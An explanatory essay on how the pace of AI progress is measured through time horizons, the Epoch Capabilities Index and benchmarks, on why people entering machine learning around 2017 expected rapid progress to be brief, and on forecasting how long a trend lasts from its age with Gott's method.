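# How long AI progress can keep its current pace, and how practitioners' expectations of it have changed since 2017

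## What the pace of AI progress is and how it is measured

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which the best AI systems gain abilities, on some stated measure. People in the field plan around it, usually without knowing how long it will last. If rapid progress will end in three years, it makes sense for a newcomer to learn the current methods thoroughly and wait for the field to settle. If it will continue for fifteen, much of what they learn this year will be out of date before they benefit from it. Many people who entered machine learning around 2017 expected rapid progress to be brief.

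Such a guess is hard to make and oddly hard to check afterwards, partly because people use the one word "progress" for several quantities.

### Level, pace and change of pace

The *level* of capability is what the best systems can do at a given moment. The *pace* is how fast that level rises, and *acceleration* and *slowing* are changes in the pace. A new model that beats every earlier one shows only that the level has risen, but commentators often mistake this for acceleration.

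The pace of progress is especially easy to misjudge when a quantity grows exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of one hour today would be two hours in seven months, four in fourteen and eight in twenty-one. The gains in hours keep growing, but the pace is constant because the horizon multiplies by the same factor each year, 2^(12/7) or about 3.3. Only a change in the doubling time counts as acceleration or slowing.

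| Horizon, starting from one hour | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time stays at 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours | 35 hours |
| Doubling time falls to 4 months after the first year | 3.3 hours | 26 hours | 210 hours |
| Doubling time rises to 12 months after the first year | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours | 13 hours |

The bottom row misleads people who look only at hours gained. The horizon gains more hours in the third year than in the second, even though the pace has dropped from 3.3 times a year to 2 times.

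Counting in doublings is a convention. Growth at a steady doubling rate could fairly be called acceleration, since the hours gained per month keep rising. Forecasters prefer doublings because going from one-minute to two-minute tasks seems more like going from one-day to two-day tasks than like adding one minute to a one-day task. Whether the two doublings are in fact alike is an empirical question.

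The convention also explains the charts. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the gap between one hour and two is as wide as the gap between eight and sixteen. If *h* is the horizon, *h₀* its starting value, *t* the time elapsed and *d* the doubling time, then

log h = log h₀ + (t / d) × log 2

This is the equation of a straight line with slope log 2 / d. The line stays straight while the doubling time is constant, steepens if it shortens and flattens if it lengthens. On a linear axis, the same steady growth looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply, so people often mistake it for a sudden take-off.

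### Training compute and single benchmarks

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It has real units and no maximum, both of which are rare among measures of AI, but it measures an input rather than capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate the two with the formula C = k log F + b, where *C* is a model's capability, *F* its training compute and *b* the quality of its algorithms. Multiplying compute by a given factor therefore adds the same amount of capability each time. From three families of Meta's Llama models, they estimate *k* at about 0.17, with a range from 0.12 to 0.20. Better methods raise *b* without changing *F*, so capability can rise while compute stays the same. Compute figures would be most useful for recent closed models, but few exist, as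 a commenter under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* pointed out.

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, measures output directly. Its weakness is saturation, when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, this usually takes one to three years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in subjects from history to genetics. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, when random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the realistic maximum is near 93%, and the differences among recent models could be noise.

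Scores from successive benchmarks can't be combined into one long record either, because they have no common unit. Without one, a score of 90% on an easy old test and 45% on a hard new one can't show whether the pace of progress has changed over five years.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to provide that unit. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. If enough other students sat both exams, examiners can use their results to work out which was harder and by how much.

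Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the current version. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which governs how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the observed scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can be placed on one scale because chains of other models and tests connect them. The program receives no release dates or compute figures, so any steady rise over time does not come from assuming steady progress.

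Benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because adding ten to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave each predicted score unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point means only a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The index has no meaningful zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Pace on this index is measured in points per year, and steady progress appears as a straight line on a linear axis.

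The formula also shows why progress on a score capped at 100% appears to slow near the top. Epoch gives the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at ECI 140 should score 25%, one at 145 should score 48%, and one at 150 should score 72%. Applying the formula to higher ECIs gives about 88% at 155, 96% at 160 and 98% at 165. If developers steadily gained five ECI points every four months, the gain in score per step would still shrink from 24 percentage points to fewer than three. Near the bottom of the curve, the gains grow with each step, so steady improvement looks like a sudden breakthrough.

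A single score can hide differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection by comparing the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. If ECI points are not equal steps in ability, a straight line of ECI scores over time does not establish that the pace of progress is constant.

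A comparison with time horizons, whose scale comes from human working time, offers a partial answer. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores have a roughly linear relationship with the logarithm of time horizons (R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 0.19 units on their original scale. Equal steps on one scale therefore roughly match equal steps on the other, although the two are built differently. The essay counters that people design benchmarks around what current models can almost do, so separate measures may share a distortion. That seems right, and it makes agreement between the ECI and time horizons weaker evidence than agreement between two independent instruments would be.

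### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon, starts from tasks and people. The original suite held 170 tasks, mostly in software. In the shortest, the solver picks out which of four files is a shell script, which takes about three seconds; in one of the long ones the solver speeds up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of each task. Models then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

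p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes *β* as the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks lengthen. The slope also fixes the 80% horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t*, with natural logarithms, gives h × e^(−1.39/β).

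Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At a factor of five, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of only 24 minutes. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about two doublings, or 14 months, after they reach 50%. As long as *β* stays the same from model to model, both horizons double at the same rate. If models became more consistent, the 80% horizon would grow faster than the 50% horizon, so claims about pace need to include the success rate.

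METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of the measure. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours; models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

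METR's human task times also depend on who is timed. They come from people new to the project, and when Kwa and colleagues compared groups on some of METR's own coding work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on internal use to argue that time horizons on real work are far shorter. METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

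Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, using the data to determine how a task's difficulty for models rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. As models improved through the flat range, their horizons would double rapidly without an equivalent gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, since release dates play no part in estimating each horizon.

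Time horizons also saturate. The estimates become imprecise when the suite has too few tasks that the model fails, whereas capped scores bunch up near the maximum. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could move the central estimate to eight hours or to twenty. By then METR had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still called the enlarged suite nearly saturated.

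### Telling a bend from a straight line

A change in the pace of AI progress is harder to measure than the pace itself, which is harder to measure than the level of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the standard approach. It compares a straight line, which represents a constant pace, with seven alternatives that allow a jump, a bend or continuous steepening. It fits each one to the early data and checks how well it predicts the later data. The choice of data points also matters, because progress can look faster when companies release models more often.

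A short record may not be enough to show which trend AI progress is following. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated histories. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But in simulations where the pace had not changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so a detection is little more than a reason to look further.

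### Forecasting a date and forecasting a duration

Most published AI forecasts are timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone, often artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The question here is how long a trend will continue at about its present pace.

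How long the current pace lasts affects when AI reaches a given milestone. Going from a one-hour time horizon to a working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, takes about 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, that is four years and four months. If the doubling time rose to twelve months after the first year, it would be six years and eight months. But a forecaster can be right about how long the pace lasts and wrong about the date if the milestone turns out to need abilities that the measure leaves out. A forecaster can also expect the pace to hold for a decade and have no opinion about AGI. A usable forecast of the pace needs a specific measure and a threshold for when the pace has ended, such as a doubling time above twelve months for two years running.

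Forecasts of both kinds draw on extrapolated trends, analysis of inputs, and expert judgement, which includes surveys and the pooled estimates of forecasting platforms. Extrapolation needs the fewest assumptions, but it ignores what drives the trend, as Ho and colleagues admit of their own projection. Analysis of inputs involves estimating how long compute, money and data can keep growing. It can identify a limit before measurements show any slowing, provided that the assumed link between inputs and capability holds. Experts can consider factors missing from the data, but their answers depend heavily on how a question is framed. Sarma and colleagues note that changing the framing while keeping the definition fixed can move survey estimates by ten to fifteen years.

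## Around 2017: why people entering the field expected rapid change to be temporary

People who entered machine learning in 2017 arrived about five years after a sudden change in the field. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest for programs that label photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet used deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns from examples which features of the data matter, instead of having programmers specify them. Within a few years deep learning dominated image and speech recognition. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In June 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper from a team at Google, introduced a network design called the transformer.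 At the time it looked mainly like a better way to translate, but today's large language models are based on it.

The winning ImageNet entry of 2017 had an error rate below 3%, and the organisers then ended the contest. The result showed only that this test left little room for improvement, but a newcomer could easily conclude that the field's biggest gains were over.

Researchers already in the field thought progress had sped up. In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues worked with AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, to survey 352 machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They asked each researcher whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the field, and 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. The median respondent had about six years of experience, so the halfway point fell around 2013, just after AlexNet.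 Because the question was about the past, people would have answered in much the same way whether deep learning had started a lasting acceleration or a burst that was about to fade, and a researcher who said progress had sped up could still expect it to slow down.

### Earlier booms and their collapses

The best-known reason to expect a slowdown was that AI had already been through two booms that ended badly. In the 1960s researchers wrote programs that searched through possible moves, plans or proofs. These worked on small problems, but the number of possibilities multiplied with every extra step. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that this "combinatorial explosion" had prevented progress on larger problems, and that no part of the field had achieved the impact its researchers promised. Britain then ended support for AI at most of its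 universities, and the American defence research agency cut its AI spending around the same time.

Funding returned around 1980 for expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. In 1984 the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would replace experts in law, medicine and finance, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI. Companies found the rules expensive to write and maintain, and the programs failed on cases that nobody had foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and funding fell again. People in the field call these periods of low funding AI winters.

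People could accept that deep learning's results were real and still expect another AI winter, because the earlier booms had also begun with real results. Researchers in those booms assumed that a method which worked on the first problems would work on harder ones. Funders supported research on that assumption and withdrew when it proved wrong. The expert-system boom lasted about seven years. A boom of the same length that began in 2012 would have ended in 2019.

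But two cases are very little evidence of how long a boom lasts, and the deep learning boom depended much less on government funding than they did, because by 2017 large companies were already using the method in profitable products such as image search and speech recognition. A winter is a collapse in funding, which can follow a slowdown in capability progress but is not the same as one.

### Self-driving cars

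Newcomers could find the first broken promise of this boom in self-driving cars. In October 2016 Tesla said that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it did not. In March 2018 an experimental self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona.

That summer a news story reported that Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and founder of a self-driving company, wanted governments to ask pedestrians to be "lawful and considerate" around self-driving cars. He was responding to a question about how a car would handle someone on a pogo stick. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He argued that this abandoned the original promise that the cars would fit into existing roads and eliminate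 traffic deaths. If governments could change everyone's behaviour, he wrote, they could do it today and save those lives without any new cars.

Driving involves many situations that, like the pogo stick, each occur very rarely, which is a problem for a system that learns from examples. A fleet that drives a million miles meets a once-in-a-million-miles event about once, which is hardly enough to learn from. To keep halving the remaining failures, developers have to cover ever rarer events, so the same amount of new data brings smaller gains. If other uses of deep learning worked this way, early success would normally be followed by a long period of slow progress.

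Most other uses of AI tolerate more errors than driving does. Driving needs a success rate far above the 50% or 80% at which METR measures time horizons, and a car has to get each decision right the first time. A search engine can show several pictures and let the user choose. The slow arrival of driverless cars was therefore good evidence about products that need near-perfect reliability, but weaker evidence about how quickly AI would improve elsewhere.

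### A one-time gain from old ideas

A less familiar argument was that the boom drew on a stock of old ideas that had needed better hardware, and that the field had used much of this stock in five years. Progress would then slow to the speed at which people have new ideas. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, was decades old by 2012, but researchers had only recently gained fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled data. In Flagship Pioneering's interview *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*, Brooks said that "all the pieces fell together" in 2012, and added that the method worked really well only for a certain set of problems.

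In July 2017 the blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with an AI Researcher*, summarised the views of a friend at one of the main industry labs. The researcher thought that hardware and data were almost the only constraints on progress. They said that if the hardware and data of 2017 had existed in the mid-1950s, the field would have reached roughly its 2017 state within ten to twenty years. They also didn't see AlphaGo as a surprising leap. Experts had thought computer Go was ten years away, and the researcher believed it probably would have taken nearly that long on academic budgets, but a company saw promising results and put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than anyone had before.

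The researcher did not predict a slowdown, though this argument seems to support expecting one. If DeepMind bought ten years of progress with one large budget, others can do the same only as long as budgets keep rising. But the same premises imply that rapid progress will continue for as long as hardware and data keep growing, so the disagreement was about whether that growth would continue.

Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, doubted that AI's rapid progress would last. He accused many people of "exponentialism", the assumption that exponential growth will continue. His main example was Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip, which he thought was ending. According to Cognitive World's *Artificial Intelligence*, he also asked whether the recent jump in AI performance was an isolated event, since no law governs how often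 such jumps occur. Elsewhere, Brooks added that training already cost more than universities could afford.

However, Moore's law is an awkward example for a sceptic. Brooks recounts that Gordon Moore had only four data points in 1965 and extrapolated for just ten years. The trend lasted about fifty years, although the doubling time lengthened from one year to more than two. Someone who argued in 1975 that no exponential lasts for ever would have been right, but the trend continued for about forty more years.

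The end of that trend also affected AI differently than sceptics expected. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, observes that it opened a "golden era of chip design", because designers turned from general-purpose chips to specialised ones, especially for machine learning. He notes that few people had expected this twenty years earlier. People who argued that the gain would be one-time counted only the ideas already waiting for hardware in 2012, since they could not know which ideas would come later, including the transformer.

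### Weaknesses of the method

In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which lists ten weaknesses of deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data, its poor handling of cause and effect, and the difficulty of explaining a system's answers. Several concern how systems perform in situations unlike their training data. One of his examples was Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Deep learning programs had become very good at it, but researchers at the company Vicarious found that performance collapsed after a change in the paddle's height that a human player would barely have noticed.

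Marcus argued that more data would not fix this. If a program does little more than interpolate between examples, extra examples widen the range of cases it handles well but do not help it outside that range. New combinations of familiar things keep appearing, so the returns from adding data should diminish. He wrote that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and proposed combining it with older techniques that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules.

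Brooks's essay explains why outsiders would overlook the problem. When a person does one task well, we infer, usually rightly, that they can do related tasks. People then make the same inference about machines. His example is a program that correctly labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who gave that description could also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether a person can eat one and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The labelling programs of 2017 could not answer these questions, because they could produce only labels and contained no knowledge of what a person is.

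Marcus was right about those programs, and people who drew sweeping conclusions from image labelling were wrong. But his example is poor support for a forecast. General-purpose models now routinely answer all of his Frisbee questions, mainly because developers trained larger neural networks on more data, an approach he thought would bring diminishing returns. Some of the ten weaknesses remain, including the difficulty of explaining a system's answers. But many people in 2018 wrongly treated a method's lasting weaknesses as evidence of how fast it would improve in other respects.

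Marcus repeated the diagnosis four years later in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). Part of his evidence was that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. That reflects adoption, which can be slow in hospitals whatever the systems can do. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Brooks's predictions and how he scores them

Most of the sceptical arguments had no dates, which makes them hard to test. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), published on 1 January 2018, is an exception. It contains forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. Brooks predicted that each development would happen "by" a given year, "no earlier than" a given year, or not in his lifetime. He believed that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He promised to review the forecasts every year until 2050, when he would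 be 95.

Three of Brooks's AI forecasts concern deep learning directly. He expected academics to be complaining about its limits by 2017, the technical press to take this up by 2018, and the popular press to run stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. This is close to what many newcomers believed, with dates added. But the press forecasts are about what journalists would write, and such stories could appear whether or not they were true. Deep learning was still advancing in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3.

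Brooks's latest assessment, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), leaves 19 predictions open, including five for events he does not expect in his lifetime. The table combines this assessment with his January scorecard.

| Prediction made in January 2018 | Date | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Correct: large language models, in 2023 |
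| A conversational agent with long-term context that does not fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic: language models still lack long-term memory |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
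| A robot that carries a parcel from van to front door | Deployed no earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. His record on robots is strong. Companies and much of the press expected far more from robots by now, but he understood why homes and human bodies are hard for machines to deal with.

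However, the form of Brooks's predictions makes his record look better. A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if progress is faster than expected, so it still counts as right if progress is much slower. Brooks acknowledges this about his dates for people on Mars, which he now considers wildly optimistic but expects to mark as "not wrong". Most of his robotics predictions take the same form, so they are a good test of whether he was too pessimistic but hardly test whether he was too optimistic.

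Two of Brooks's entries also depend on how he defines success. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, Google's self-driving company, already appears to offer this in several cities. Brooks objects that people still help the cars remotely, and he has a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that only look like what he said would take longer. His objection describes the technology fairly, but he agreed to count services with remote help for his fifty-city prediction, and by that looser standard the 2032 prediction has already failed.

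Brooks's "next big thing" prediction matters more here, because it is the nearest he came to forecasting language models. He counts it as a hit because large language models became the accepted next big thing in 2023 and, as he had predicted, the crucial paper already existed when he wrote. He admits that he had no idea what the thing would be. But he had predicted something beyond deep learning, which language models are not. He had written in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), quoted in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions* (2022), that a next big thing derived from deep learning would earn him a bad grade. By that standard, he was wrong about everything but the year, since the rapid change continued within deep learning, which was supposed to have run its course.

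His list also contains nothing about programs that write software or prove theorems, where much of the later progress took place. A good record on robots and deployment is therefore weak evidence about the pace of progress in language and reasoning. Brooks himself says that research ideas, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming the speeds are the same.

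Brooks still expects disappointment. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter might be imminent, as Hiltzik reported in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). It hadn't come two years later, when Brooks described "peak popular hype" and massive investment that he doubts the next decade's results will repay.

### What people in the field expected

First-person accounts show how these arguments looked to people deciding whether to stay in the field. They come from people who chose to write about their careers, so they can't show how common any view was. People also tend to remember their expectations as closer to what happened than they were, so statements made at the time deserve more weight.

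Alberto Romero, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, was still fairly new to the field when he published "5 Reasons Why I Left the AI Industry" in April 2021. He had worked at a Spanish startup that was trying to build a real-time sign language translator, until it laid him off in late 2020 as it headed for bankruptcy. Talk of imminent general intelligence had drawn him to AI, but he found himself collecting, cleaning and labelling data so that a model could recognise a cat. He wrote that deep learning was not the future of AI, that researchers weren't heading in the right direction to build human-level systems, and that he might come back when he saw such systems on the horizon.

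Many of the people he cited to support his doubts were leading figures in deep learning. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who led the AlexNet team, as saying of the field's methods, "throw it all away and start again". He also cited Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for the view that machines needed common sense and were not close to having it. The three shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks. A newcomer who expected the current methods to stop producing progress was often repeating what the field's most successful researchers said.

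About three and a half years later, Romero republished the article in The Algorithmic Bridge with comments. He wrote that recent progress had surprised him as much as AlphaGo had, and that ChatGPT had changed many people's views. He now expected human-level AI sooner than he had before, and said that if he were 23 again he would try ten times as hard to get into a big AI lab. But he still thought that deep learning was not enough by itself, that human-level AI was not imminent, and that a bubble would pop.

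The comments also show the effect of hindsight. In 2021 he wrote that superintelligent machines "may remain forever in the realm of science fiction". In the later version he sees no barrier in principle to human-level AI, and believes that he saw none in 2021 either and was playing devil's advocate. That may be true, but the 2021 article alone doesn't suggest it.

Others expected from the beginning that rapid progress would continue. In The Real AI, the machine learning researcher David Krueger describes taking Hinton's online course in late 2012. Until then he had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Within an afternoon his estimate fell to a couple of decades. He was persuaded partly by the results and partly by the explanation that deep networks learn their own descriptions of the data, build complex features out of simpler ones, and represent many combinations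 of attributes efficiently. If this was why they worked, then unlike someone who knew only that AI had boomed and collapsed before, he had grounds to expect them to work on much more than photographs.

Krueger started his master's degree in Montreal in 2013, several years before the newcomers of 2017, and his account of the pace he expected is a later recollection. But he reproduces an email he sent to his research group during the debate that followed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In it he sides mostly with the "alarmists" and calls for radically refocusing research on the risks of AI. The email confirms that he took advanced AI seriously at the time, though it gives no dates.

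In The Real AI, Krueger recalls that he had expected to find that experts had good reasons not to worry about very advanced AI, that they looked forward to it replacing humanity, or that they hadn't really thought about it. Mostly, they hadn't thought about it. When he told his labmates over drinks what he expected from superhuman AI, they looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that he had a view at all. If that was typical, many newcomers may have got the idea that rapid progress would be brief from people who had never tried to work out how long it would last.

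## How long a trend should be expected to last, and how that expectation should change as it survives

Someone who distrusted every argument about deep learning in 2017 could still forecast how long the boom would last from its age, which was about five years. Gott (1993), a paper in *Nature* by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, describes the method. Gott had used it in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed that the moment of his visit was not special, so it was equally likely to fall anywhere in the Wall's life and had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. As Gott later recalled in *New Scientist*, he told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years.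 It came down 20 years after his visit.

### A forecast from age alone

The general formula takes two steps. Let *T* be the age of a trend and *f* the share of its life that has already passed, so that its total life is T/f. The trend lasts at least *y* more years if T/f is at least T + y, which means that *f* is no larger than T/(T + y). If the moment of observation is random, *f* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below a given value is that value itself:

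P(at least y more years) = T / (T + y)

If deep learning's boom began with AlexNet in 2012, it was five years old in 2017 (*T* = 5). The chance that it would last at least five more years was 5/10, so the median end date was 2022. The middle 50% interval ran from about 1.7 to 15 more years, or from late 2018 to 2032. The chance that rapid progress would last until 2026 was 5/14, or 36%. Gott usually gives a 95% interval, from 1/39 of the age to 39 times the age, which here runs from about seven weeks to 195 years.

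It was therefore reasonable to expect rapid progress to end by the early 2020s, even without an argument about why it would end. Being sure of this was not reasonable, since the same formula gives a one in four chance that rapid progress would last beyond 2032. The average expected duration is not useful here, because the small chances of enormous durations make it infinite.

### Objections to Gott's argument

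The result depends heavily on when the trend began, which the formula can't determine. A newcomer could have counted from 1986, when backpropagation became widely known, or from AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

| Assumed start | Age in 2017 | Median end | Chance of lasting to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | 31 years | 2048 | 78% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 years | 2022 | 36% |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 1 year | 2018 | 10% |

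AlexNet is the best of the three starting points for a boom in results, but people chose it after seeing what followed. Someone can argue for either a short or a long boom by choosing a different starting point.

Also, 2017 was probably not a random moment. Gott (2007) explains in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that he wouldn't use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests come to see it begin. People who enter a field because of a boom don't arrive at a random time either, but it is hard to tell which way this biases the forecast. If AlexNet's novelty attracted them, they came early. But if the number of entrants doubles every two years until the boom ends, about half arrive in the last two years.

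The most serious objection is that the formula uses nothing known about the trend except its age. Gott accepts that other information can narrow the forecast. On the day his 1993 paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, which gave a 95% interval of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Gott narrowed this to 72 to 4,295 days using the terms of earlier presidents, and then to 226 to 2,796 days by adding election dates, the two-term limit and the risks of death or removal. Clinton stayed in office for 2,795 more days. For AI in 2017, the equivalent information was about how fast budgets, chips and data could grow.

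In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Caves goes further and argues that the derivation doesn't support any forecast about a thing whose age is known. A dog picked at random has a 50% chance of being in the first half of its life, but this doesn't mean that a particular twelve-year-old dog has a 50% chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves found 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott declined. When Caves checked in 2008, he found that he would have won all six bets.

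Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that the formula works for the whole sample. He tested it on whole samples himself. For the 313 national leaders in power on the day his paper appeared, his 95% intervals were right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one still undecided when he wrote in 2007. But the newcomer of 2017 had only one boom to judge and knew its age, so the question resembles Caves's bet on an individual dog.

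For such a case, Caves says, the forecaster needs a prior belief about how long things of this kind last. Let S(t) be the share expected to reach age *t*. The chance that something of age *T* lasts *y* more years is S(T + y)/S(T), which excludes lifetimes shorter than *T*. This equals Gott's formula only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, so that doubling the age halves the share expected to reach it. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best available when the forecaster can identify no typical time scale, and shouldn't be used otherwise. Dogs plainly have a typical lifespan. AI booms may have one too, but two earlier booms are too few to establish it. Gott's formula was therefore a fair starting point in 2017, if the forecaster was ready to drop it for better information.

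### Revising the forecast as the trend survives

Suppose the newcomer looked again in 2021 and found that rapid progress had continued. The boom was now nine years old, and the same method gave it a 64% chance (9/14) of lasting five more years, to 2026, up from 36%.

The rise does not mean that 36% was a mistake. In 2017 the chance of surviving to 2021 was 5/9. If the boom survived, the later forecast for 2026 would be 9/14, and if it ended, the later forecast would be zero. The average of these two, weighted by their chances, is

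(5/9 × 9/14) + (4/9 × 0) = 5/14

which is the original forecast. Today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A forecaster who expects to be more confident next year, on average over all the possible news, already has a reason to be more confident now.

The martingale property rules out revisions that are predictable on average, but it allows a long run of revisions in one direction. Under Gott's formula, the median end is always as far in the future as the start is in the past. A forecast made in 2017 puts it at 2022, one made in 2021 at 2030, and one made in 2026 at 2040. Every year that the boom survives moves the median end two years later. To someone who reads only the published dates, the forecaster seems never to learn. But if the boom had ended, the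 forecaster would have suddenly moved the date earlier, and that possibility balances the small revisions.

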